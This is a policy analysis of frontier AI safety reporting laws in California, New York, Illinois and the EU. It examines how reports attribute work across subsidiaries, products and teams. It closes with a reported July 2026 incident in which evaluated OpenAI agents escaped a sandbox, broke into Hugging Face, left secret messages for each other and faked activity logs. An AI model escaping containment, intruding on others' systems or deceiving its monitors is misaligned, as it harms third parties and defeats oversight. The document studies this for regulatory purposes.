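# Mandatory reporting of frontier AI safety: attributing activities across teams, products and contractors

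## What frontier AI developers must report, and when a report is complete

Mandatory safety reporting for frontier AI requires the companies that train the most capable AI models to tell governments, and to some extent the public, about the dangers of those models, the companies' precautions and any serious incidents. California passed the first such state law in the United States in September 2025. New York and Illinois followed, and the European Union has its own rules under its AI Act. The large developers were already publishing safety documents voluntarily, but California's legislators found that not all of them did so consistently or in enough detail to protect the public.

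The reporting duties apply to a company as a whole, but the work they cover is spread across many teams and partly done outside the company. At a hypothetical large developer, a safety team tests each new model for dangerous capabilities, such as help with making weapons. Product teams set the filters in the chat assistant and the coding tool, and they are the first to hear when a customer finds a way around them. A security group guards the model weights, which are the numbers adjusted in training and needed to run a copy of the model. Outside testers work on the model under contract for a few weeks and hand over their findings. Real companies describe similar arrangements. One developer's statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), describes close coordination on incidents across research, engineering, safety,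 legal, communications and policy teams.

Nobody in such a company could write the whole report from personal knowledge. The head of the safety team knows her team's tests, but she may not know that a product team loosened a filter for one large customer, or that the security group spent a weekend investigating an odd login. Someone, often in the legal or policy department, has to gather the information from the other teams, and the report will omit anything that person doesn't hear about.

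### Who must report, and about what

The definitions come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), and New York and Illinois adopted them almost word for word. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or has begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. To deploy a model means to make it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, so giving a model to outside testers is not deployment.

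These definitions may change. SB 53 directs the California Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether people outside a company could verify that the law covers it. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invites comments on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

What a developer has to report turns mostly on the phrase "catastrophic risk". In SB 53 this is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to take one of these forms:

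- the model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

Information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count, and neither does harm that the model did not materially contribute to.

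A "critical safety incident" is an event that has already happened, and there are four kinds. Three require harm: someone gains access to, alters or steals the model weights, resulting in death or bodily injury; a catastrophic risk comes to pass and does harm; or the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured. The fourth requires no harm and occurs when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside any test built to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

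### The duties and their deadlines

The table below follows the statutes for the three states and *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the AI evaluation organisation METR, for Europe. The later two state statutes are New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

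| Law | Applies from | Regular duties of large developers | Deadline for incident reports | Recipient of incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Already in force | Safety framework; transparency report on each new or substantially modified model; summary of internal-use assessments, quarterly by default | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services |
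| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The same three documents; disclosure statement on ownership and contacts, renewed every two years | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | The same three documents; yearly disclosure statement; yearly outside audit | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
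| EU, AI Act with its Code of Practice | August 2025 for signatories of the Code; enforcement from August 2026 | Model evaluation, security measures and risk management | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | European AI Office |

The framework is a public document in which a large developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Under California's SB 53, it must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, mitigations, the use of third parties, the security of unreleased weights, internal governance and the risks of the developer's own use of its models. The developer must then follow the framework. New York requires the framework to describe these matters "in detail", a phrase that is not in California's text.

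Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a model. A smaller developer's report need only give a website, a means of contact, the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and other steps taken under its framework. A system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model, meets this requirement if it contains all this information. Illinois also requires the summaries in machine-readable form.

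The internal-use summary is confidential and covers models used inside the company, including those not yet released to customers. California's bill originally called for public disclosure, but according to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments made the summaries confidential, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The summary is due quarterly unless the developer proposes another reasonable schedule. In California the developer can make this change by writing to the Office of Emergency Services, while in New York the state's office must agree to it.

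Incident reports are short. The developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain description, and on California's form also states whether the event involved internal use of a model. The 24-hour warning goes to the police or public safety body appropriate to the danger. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident, and the meaning of "discover" matters a good deal in a company with many teams. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Europe requires more follow-up, which Kodama and Chen describe as interim reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution, with a root-cause analysis and the chain of events.

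The European compute threshold is also lower, at a tenth of the American one. The rules cover companies that used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code of Practice, which explains how to comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign and has to show by other means that it complies.

Commentators disagree about when the Illinois duties start. National Law Review (2026) gives 1 January 2028 for transparency reports and incident reports. The statute supports an earlier date, because the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, of the duties in question, only the framework and the audit have their own 2028 dates. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) also has most provisions starting in January 2027. On that reading, during 2027 a large developer must summarise for Illinois the assessments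 it made under its framework, even though Illinois does not require a framework until 2028. California does require one that year, so the gap will affect few developers.

In all three states, the attorney general is mainly responsible for enforcement. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. These penalties apply to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the penalty clauses do not mention them. Under New York's law, a large developer can still argue that another person or company was responsible for a harm. A company with many suppliers will often be able to make this argument.

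### What the laws ask about safety efforts

The state laws require a developer to report on its safety assessments, mitigations and governance. It must describe how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does then, who reviews the decision to deploy and how it makes sure its staff follow the procedure. None of the three laws requires figures for safety spending or staff numbers, so a developer with three hundred safety researchers and one with five could file documents under identical headings.

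The disclosure statement in New York and Illinois comes closest to giving regulators a way to obtain staff numbers. The statutes list its contents as names, addresses, significant owners and contact persons, but they also require it to contain all the information that the regulator demands. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, add that New York's new office can make rules. If a regulator tried this, a developer would have a fair case in replying that the statement exists to identify the company and its owners.

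Signatories of Europe's Code commit to giving their risk-management teams appropriate resources, and to giving model evaluators adequate computing power, staff, engineering support and time. The recommended minimum for evaluators is twenty business days of access to the model. Kodama and Chen mention no duty to report how much a company provided, and without that figure it is hard to check whether the resources were adequate.

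### Federal legislation at the end of 2026

Congress has several proposals before it, including two bills introduced on 23 July 2026 and described in National Law Review. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would set a uniform national standard with model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and 24-hour reporting of critical incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to throttle or shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. The broader Great American AI Act was a discussion draft in June. Meanwhile, the executive branch has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, even as state bills converge on requiring published safety frameworks.

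*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the latest account, published in November for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats federal policy as still to come and offers California's experience as evidence to inform it. The binding duties on American developers at the end of 2026 therefore appear to be those of the states. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and it lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting rule in place of compliance with its own.

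### Correct reports and complete reports

A report is correct if what it says is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that belongs in it. These terms come from nuclear safeguards. Suppose a developer reports that its safety team tested a new model for help with biological weapons and found the results below the company's threshold. If the tests ran and the results were as stated, the report is correct. If a product team had meanwhile found a phrasing that got dangerous answers from the model, and the report omits it, the report is still correct but incomplete. A reader can check correctness by comparing each statement with the evidence, but checking completeness requires some knowledge of the company that did not come from the report.

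A report is complete in law when it contains everything the statute requires, and complete in substance when it contains everything a reader would need to judge the dangers and the developer's handling of them. A developer can meet the first standard without meeting the second. For example, if thieves copy a frontier model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident in California, New York or Illinois, because their reporting rules count it as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. Under the European Code, the developer would have to report the same theft within five days. SB 53 is not consistent in its definition, because its whistleblower chapter also counts property damage or loss.

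Ziosi and co-authors also mention cases in which models have gained unauthorised access to external databases. Under the state definitions, such an intrusion is reportable only if it causes catastrophic harm, if a loss of control leads to death or injury, or if the model deceived its own developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Many intrusions would meet none of these conditions. According to Ziosi and co-authors, one of California's remaining tasks is to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

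No official list defines completeness in substance, which is its weakness as a standard. A regulator, an insurer and a hospital that runs the model would each write a different list. Legislators therefore prefer the legal standard, under which a company can know in advance whether it has complied.

Someone has to check whether developers meet even the legal standard. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi et al. describe the same law as one that trusts companies to disclose and empowers government to verify. The text of SB 53 better supports the critics' view. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports it receives,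 but the Act contains no power to inspect a developer or demand its records.

### A simple model of completeness

It helps to follow a single matter on its way into a report. The matter might be a test result, a weakness in a filter or an incident. First, the law has to require it. Then somebody in the company has to record it, the record has to reach the people who write the report, and those people have to disclose it. A matter that drops out at any point is missing at the end. Write *L* for the share of relevant matters that the law requires, *R* for the share of those that staff record, *U* for the share of the recorded matters that they pass upward, and *D* for the share of the passed-up matters that the report discloses. Then

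completeness in substance = *L* × *R* × *U* × *D*

and completeness in law leaves out the first factor, since a report cannot fall short in law by omitting what the law never required:

completeness in law = *R* × *U* × *D*.

In an invented example, a reader needs 100 pieces of information, and the law requires the developer to report 90 of them. Staff record 72 of those, about 58 reach the report's writers, and about 55 appear in the report. Completeness in substance is therefore about 0.55 (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95). Completeness in law, which counts only the 90 required items, is about 0.61. No single step looks bad, and the writers, who disclose 95 per cent of what they receive, could sincerely call their work thorough.

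In the model, each share is a fraction of what survived the previous step, so 0.8 for recording means 80 per cent of the 90 matters that the law requires. If an auditor measured recording against all 100 matters, she would get 0.72, and multiplying that by 0.9 would count the first loss twice. When each share is measured against what survived the previous step, the shares multiply exactly, even if the steps are not independent.

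A company-wide share can also hide where the losses occur. If the safety team and the product teams each hold half of the recorded matters, and the safety team passes up 95 per cent of its matters while the product teams pass up 65 per cent, the average is still 0.8, but seven of every eight lost matters come from the product teams. Better drafting at head office would help little. With the other figures unchanged, perfect disclosure would raise completeness in substance from 0.55 to 0.58, while improving recording from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise it to 0.62.

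The model counts every matter equally, but one missing account of an AI model that escaped control would outweigh dozens of missing minor test results, so weighting each matter by its severity would be fairer. The disclosure share also depends on who is reading. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The law also exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services may therefore have a fairly complete account of a matter while the public has none.

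### Risks that nobody assessed

Under SB 53, a large developer must send the state a summary every three months of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" arising from the company's own use of its frontier models. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page for the state's reporting portal, repeats the clause without explaining it further, and the New York and Illinois statutes use the same phrase. Because the duty covers only assessments, a summary that omits a risk nobody has assessed is still legally complete.

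For example, a developer's internal use of its models might pose 100 serious risks, of which its staff have assessed 60, with none of those 60 lost afterwards. If the statute required an account of every such risk, *L* would be 1 and *R* would be 0.6, and the developer would be 40 risks short of its legal duty. Under the actual wording, *L* is 0.6 and the other shares are 1, so the developer has complied in full. The reader at the Office of Emergency Services learns of the same 60 risks in both cases.

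The word "any" also broadens the duty, because SB 53 does not define an assessment. On a natural reading, the clause covers both the safety team's formal evaluation and a product team's memo on what the coding tool might do with access to company servers. The more assessments a developer's teams make, and the more widely these are spread across the company, the more work it takes to collect and report them. That gives a company some reason to assess less, or to avoid calling its work an "assessment".

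A large developer's framework must describe how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. A developer that fails to follow its framework is liable to a penalty, so skipping a promised assessment breaks the law even though it does not breach the clause on summaries. But this protection covers only what the framework promises, and the company writes the framework. For example, a promise to assess only the main research model before wide internal use would not cover a product team's experiments with an older model.

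A smaller ambiguity is that a developer might read "assessment of catastrophic risk" to mean only an assessment that found such a risk, and send nothing when its staff concluded there was none. Elsewhere, SB 53 refers to assessments of "the potential for catastrophic risk", which favours the wider reading that reassuring results belong in the summary too. The difference matters a good deal to the state because it can learn from a reassuring assessment which questions the company asked.

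### Statements made in good faith

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about its management of that risk. It also forbids large developers to mislead about their compliance with their own frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. New York and Illinois have the same prohibition and exception.

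A developer must both believe its statement (good faith) and have grounds for that belief (reasonableness). Suppose the policy officer who collects material for the transparency report writes that the company knows of no way round the filters on biological weapons. She believes this, but it is false, because a product team found one three weeks earlier and told nobody outside the team. The company could make a strong case that the statement was reasonable if she had asked every team with access to the model and each had answered no in writing. The case would be much weaker if she had asked only the safety team. The Act does not say how much inquiry is enough, and it does not require a record of who was asked.

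Some such exception is hard to avoid. Without one, a developer would risk a penalty for every honest error in a long technical document, and its lawyers would cut the document to the minimum. The drawback is that the exception best protects a company whose employees are slow to pass on bad news, provided the company can show it had a sensible procedure for asking them.

The good-faith exception covers only statements. SB 53 separately penalises failing to file a compliant document and failing to report an incident, and its text provides no good-faith defence for either. A developer that missed its 15-day deadline because a product team delayed passing on news of an incident would have to argue that it had not yet discovered the incident.

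## Which companies, models and products a report covers

The reporting boundary defines which companies, models and activities a report covers. It has to be set before anyone can collect information from a developer's teams. Nobody questions a team outside the boundary, so the report will omit that team's test results and incidents even if everyone inside answers fully. A narrow boundary in the statute lowers *L*, the share of relevant matters that the law requires to be reported. If the developer draws the boundary more narrowly than the law does, *L* stays the same and the information is lost inside the company.

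California has not finished deciding which companies its reporting rules cover. Ziosi and co-authors list this among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

### Groups with several subsidiaries

SB 53 places its duties on the "person" who trained the model. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not define "person" and counts affiliates only in its revenue test. Affiliates' revenue therefore helps determine whether a developer is classed as large, but the affiliates do not take on the developer's duties.

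A group might have three subsidiaries. Training Co. trains a frontier model, Sales Co. sells access to it, and Safeguards Co. runs the filters that block dangerous requests. Training Co. has revenue of only $20 million a year, while Sales Co. earns $900 million from customers. Because the law combines affiliates' revenue, Training Co. is a large frontier developer and must publish a framework. The other two did not train a frontier model, so on a literal reading the law imposes no duties on them.

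The split makes it unclear when the transparency report is due. A developer must publish one when it makes a model available to a "third party", and SB 53 does not specify whether an affiliate counts as one. If it does, the report is due when Training Co. hands the model to Sales Co. If not, Training Co. could argue that it has deployed nothing, and Sales Co. could argue that it is not a developer. A court would probably reject these arguments, since Training Co. is supplying customers through Sales Co., but the text does not rule them out. The handover to Safeguards Co. does not raise this problem, because giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it is not deployment.

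SB 53's ban on misleading statements also applies only to frontier developers. If Sales Co. falsely tells a hospital that the filters stop every request for help with weapons, the hospital would have to rely on general consumer or contract law. Safeguards Co. may also be the first to learn of a way around the filters, but SB 53 doesn't require it to tell Training Co. The best protection is Training Co.'s own framework, which must describe its mitigations and internal governance. If the framework relies on filters that Safeguards Co. runs, Training Co. can hardly show that it follows the framework unless Safeguards Co. regularly gives it information.

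OpenAI has such a structure. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* lists five OpenAI entities among the defendants: OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC, OpenAI Global, OpenAI Holdings and OpenAI OpCo. According to its summary of the complaint, the Foundation is the nonprofit that governs the organisation and publishes the official specifications for how ChatGPT's models should behave. The Florida Attorney General's complaint describes the Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as separate Delaware corporations. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from November 2026, names only those two and refers to them collectively as "OpenAI".

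A safety report needs to make clear from the start which company is responsible for what, whereas a prosecutor can name several companies and let the court sort out their responsibilities. SB 53 requires a transparency report to give the developer's website and a means of contact, but not a list of its affiliates. The ownership disclosures in New York and Illinois will help regulators there see who owns a developer, but they won't show which subsidiary runs the filters.

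An investor's revenue can also put a developer over the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. The law firm Steptoe reads "affiliates" as potentially including major investors, but under the statute an investor counts only if it controls the developer, directly or through other companies. A start-up with $50 million in revenue is therefore a large frontier developer if a company with $10 billion in revenue controls it, but not if that company holds a 30 per cent stake without control. SB 53 does not define control, so it is unclear whether an investor with a veto over the budget, for example, would count.

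### The European definition of a provider

The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. If a retailer pays a laboratory to build a model and then sells it under its own brand, the retailer is the provider. In California, the duties would fall on the laboratory that trained the model, provided the model was large enough.

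The European rule applies to the company that decided to sell the model and that customers know, while the Californian rule applies to the company most likely to have the test results. A European retailer that only ordered a model would need a contract giving it access to those results to fill in its own documents.

The two systems also differ when one company modifies another's model. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the modifying company becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Below that level, the original provider remains responsible for the original model. Under SB 53, a model's computing power includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning. But the law's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used", which suggests that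 each company must reach the threshold by itself.

These two clauses can leave a frontier model without a frontier developer. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a second company fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model, but neither company has used more than 10^26 operations, so on a literal reading neither has to report. In Europe the laboratory would be a provider once it placed its model on the market under its own name. It would also have the stricter duties for models that the AI Act presumes to pose systemic risk, because it used more than 10^25 operations in training. The second company would not become a provider, because its fine-tuning used about 22 per cent as many operations as the original training.

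The Californian result would be the same if the two companies belonged to one group, because SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue but not their computing power. A regulator could argue that the subsidiaries had acted as a single person, or that the second company should count the original training run as its own, but the statute does not settle either point. A one-line amendment combining affiliates' computing power would remove most of the difficulty.

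### Joint ventures and double counting

Companies that report greenhouse-gas emissions also have to deal with jointly owned operations. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used standard for corporate emissions accounts, lets a company choose between two approaches. Under the "equity share" approach, a company counts a portion of each operation's emissions equal to its ownership stake. Under the control approach, it counts all emissions from operations it controls and none from those it doesn't.

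Suppose a venture emits 100 units. One company runs it and owns 60 per cent, and another owns the remaining 40 per cent. The total across their two reports depends on which approach each company has chosen.

| Majority owner's approach | Minority owner's approach | Majority owner reports | Minority owner reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Ownership | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Control | Control | 100 | 0 | 100 |
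| Control | Ownership | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Ownership | Control | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Both owners have followed the standard in every row, yet one mix of approaches counts 40 units twice and the other leaves out 40. Someone who sees only one owner's report can't tell which has happened. To get a reliable total, a regulator has to require the same approach from everyone, or at least require each company to state which approach it used and for which ventures.

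For AI safety, the better approach depends on what the report contains. Spending and staff time can be divided by ownership. If two companies own 60% and 40% of a venture with 100 full-time safety researchers, one adds 60 researchers to its figure and the other adds 40. Incidents can't sensibly be divided this way. If a model escapes control at the venture, somebody has to report the whole event, and the company that runs the venture is best placed to do so.

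Double counting also does less harm with incidents than with emissions. If both owners report the same escape, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services can compare the dates and descriptions and see that it was one event. But if each owner leaves the report to the other, the official may never hear of the escape. Incident reporting rules should therefore allow some overlap and have each owner name the other in its report.

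### Regulating the company instead of the model

SB 53 mixes the two approaches. Its framework covers a company's practices for all its frontier models, while each transparency report covers one model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) would focus more on the company than SB 53 does. They argue that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers, whereas much of the policy debate has been about whether to regulate AI models or their uses.

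There is a good case for a company-wide reporting duty, because many dangers are not tied to a single model. An intruder in the company's network might copy the weights of several models at once. An employee might misuse a research version that has no product name, or a team might give agents running on three different models access to the same servers. A company-wide duty covers these cases without anyone having to attribute them to a model first.

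It would also make the method of counting computing power less important. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that some methods would let developers hide substantial parts of their work, for example by excluding abandoned branches of training and repeated computation. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the version it keeps and 5 × 10^25 on branches it abandons, the project uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, but the model is below California's threshold if the abandoned branches don't count. SB 53 refers to "the original training run" and does not mention abandoned branches.

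*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* also favours counting "teacher" models, whose outputs developers use to train other, usually smaller, models. SB 53's counting rule does not mention teachers either. A developer could train a very large model, keep it in-house, and sell only small models trained on its outputs. Whether each small model needs a transparency report would then depend on whether it is a "substantially modified version" of the large one. Under a company-wide rule, the developer would have to report on its work either way.

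The main objection is that a company's size is a rough guide to the danger of its work. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed. Governor Gavin Newsom made a related point about models in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter AI safety bill. He wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", as quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The same criticism could be made of focusing on the largest companies.

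The Center for Data Innovation would rather define frontier models by their capabilities, and wants Congress to direct a federal centre to develop a definition that changes with the technology. It notes that the EU already defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and lets the Commission change the thresholds itself, whereas SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. A capability test would track danger more closely than a test based on revenue or computing power. But a developer would have to build and test a model before it knew whether the law applied, and outsiders would have trouble checking the result. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that let a company know whether it is covered before it starts training.

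Company-wide regulation also leaves room for dispute over which entities count as part of the company. A developer could move its riskiest research into a joint venture that it does not control, and the regulator would face the 60/40 problem again. Reports could become vaguer too. If a company reports only that it "tests all its models before release", a hospital cannot tell whether anyone tested the version it is using, with the filters it has.

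The most workable rule would probably make the company as a whole responsible for reporting and require it to report on each model separately, so readers know which model each result came from. Whether a company has to file would depend on its size or spending, so it could not escape the duty by splitting a training run. This rule would miss dangerous models from small companies, so legislators would need a separate one based on capability.

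### One model in several products

A transparency report describes a model, but most people use a product built on it. A chat assistant, a coding tool and a service for other businesses may all use the same model. Some safeguards are trained into the model, such as refusing certain requests, while others are part of the product, such as a filter that scans each question before the model receives it. If the safety team tests the model through the chat assistant, the results will reflect the assistant's filter and may not apply to the coding tool.

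SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise its assessments of the model but does not require a separate entry for each product. A report could therefore give accurate results for the best-protected product and omit the least protected one. A short table with one row per product, listing its filters, the date of its last test and the team responsible, would largely fix this. The company would need such a list anyway to know whom to ask for information.

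Safeguards can also differ between the public version of a model and the version that staff use. According to KQED, when OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills internally, it turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, so that it could measure those skills accurately. That is a sound reason, but a transparency report on the public version would not describe the conditions of such a test.

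Under SB 53, a developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model. The law does not define the phrase, but it requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a change is substantial, so the developer sets the threshold. A change to a filter may not count, because it leaves the model's weights as they were. Yet a product team that loosens a filter for a large customer could make dangerous help easier to get than months of retraining would. Developers could cover such changes by stating in their frameworks that a major change to a product's safeguards counts as a substantial modification.

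### Adding up small amounts

A further problem is that a series of small changes can together exceed a reporting threshold that none of them passes alone. Regulators of toxic chemicals have faced the same problem with small quantities. The US Toxics Release Inventory is a public register of listed chemicals that industrial sites release or otherwise manage as waste. A site must report on a chemical once the whole site's use over the year passes a threshold. If four departments each use 3,000 pounds of a solvent with a 10,000-pound threshold, the site has used 12,000 pounds and must report, even though no department passed the threshold alone.

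A company therefore cannot avoid reporting by spreading the solvent over more departments, and someone at the site has to track the total used. Whether the company must report still depends on where the site ends. Two factories in different towns that each use 6,000 pounds would both stay below the threshold, although their owner has used 12,000 pounds in total.

The same arithmetic applies to model updates. Suppose a developer's framework calls for a new transparency report when a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities rises by 10 points. The developer then releases four updates that each raise the score by 3 points. No update requires a report if staff compare each one with the update before, but the fourth does if they compare it with the last version they reported on, because the score has risen by 12 points since then. Under SB 53 the developer can choose either comparison.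 Comparing with the last reported version is clearly better, since the other method would allow a model to change almost completely without a new report.

Adding up computing power makes less sense across separate models. A developer that trains four models with 3 × 10^25 operations each uses 1.2 × 10^26 in total, but none counts as a frontier model under SB 53 because the law measures each model separately. Pounds of solvent add up to a larger hazard fairly directly, but four mid-sized models do not have the abilities of one model trained with four times as much computing power. The combined total is more useful as a sign of the company's resources, which is how a company-based rule would use it.

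### Models used inside the company

A model that is never released outside the company does not get a transparency report, so only the framework and the confidential internal-use summaries cover it. To write either document, the developer has to know which models count as in internal use, and researchers disagree about that.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as internally deployed if its developer uses it for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining the company's core infrastructure. Earlier papers defined internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The 2026 paper objects that this leaves out models that are on public sale but also do sensitive work inside the laboratory. One of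 its examples is Codex, OpenAI's coding product, which the earlier definition would exclude even though OpenAI says its research team used it to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases.

The choice of definition can greatly change a reported figure. For example, a developer might use 100 units of computing power to run models for its own staff. An unreleased model uses 10 of them for research, and a public model uses 60 for writing training code and 30 for drafting emails. Under the older definition, internally deployed models account for 10 per cent of the total. If the developer counts privileged tasks instead, research and training code bring the share to 70 per cent. But Charnock and colleagues classify whole models, and the public model qualifies because it writes training code, so the developer could also count the emails and report 100 per cent. A regulator could not compare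 two companies' percentages without knowing which method each had used.

SB 53 avoids part of this dispute by referring to internal use of any of the developer's frontier models, released or not. The European Code of Practice also requires a developer to describe how it has used a model, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what information to disclose, and they suggest contents in four categories. The right-hand column below, which is not part of their proposal, lists the teams at a typical developer that would probably have the answers.

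| Category | Examples of information to disclose | Teams likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Relation to the company's public models; scores on tests of AI research skills; share of internal computing power | Research, evaluation, computing infrastructure |
| Usage | Kinds of tasks; how long models work without human steering; share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews | Every team that uses the models |
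| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and controls; attempts to defeat them; results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Safety, security |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; number and seniority of staff with access; planned responses to worrying behaviour | Security, legal, policy, senior management |

The usage questions are the hardest to answer, because the information is spread over the whole company. For example, three teams might change the training process. Experts review 900 of the first team's 1,000 changes and 50 of the second team's 100, while the third team keeps no count. The developer can report that experts reviewed 86 per cent of the first two teams' changes. If it doesn't say that the figure excludes the third team, readers will assume it covers the whole company.

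Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They acknowledge that details of internal computing might reveal a company's research strategy, and that news of a large shift towards internal use might push competitors to speed up. They therefore propose publishing short summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside reviewers. They concede that a regulator might still find a company's practices worrying. That risk gives developers a reason to choose the narrower definition wherever the law lets them choose.

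### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. KQED reports that OpenAI attributed the break-in to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. The pre-release model was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente*. OpenAI would therefore never have had to publish a transparency report on it.

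The state's view was that OpenAI did not have to report the incident either. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require harm, and this incident does not appear to fit any of those three. The news reports describe no injuries. Damage to data could count towards the Act's $1 billion threshold, which covers intangible property, but nobody has reported a loss on that scale.

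The remaining kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, requires no injury or damage. Mission Local reports that METR investigated the incident with OpenAI's permission and found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking the logs looks very much like deceiving whoever monitors them.

On the statute's plain wording, its exclusion for evaluations probably does not apply to the safety evaluation OpenAI was running, although KQED explains the gap by saying that the law expressly excludes that kind of evaluation. The exclusion covers deception only within an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking skills. One can argue that the test did invite deception, because a model told to hack will naturally try to avoid detection, but the agents' instructions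 did not extend to misleading OpenAI's own staff.

The deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and OpenAI would have its best defence here. It could argue that the agents were trying to do well on a test and that their conduct, though serious, did not make mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss materially more likely. Its critics could answer that a model able to escape, break into another company and falsify its logs has shown most of the skills a catastrophe would require. SB 53 gives no method for deciding between these arguments. Snow made his statement before METR published its findings in late August, so it is weak evidence on this point.

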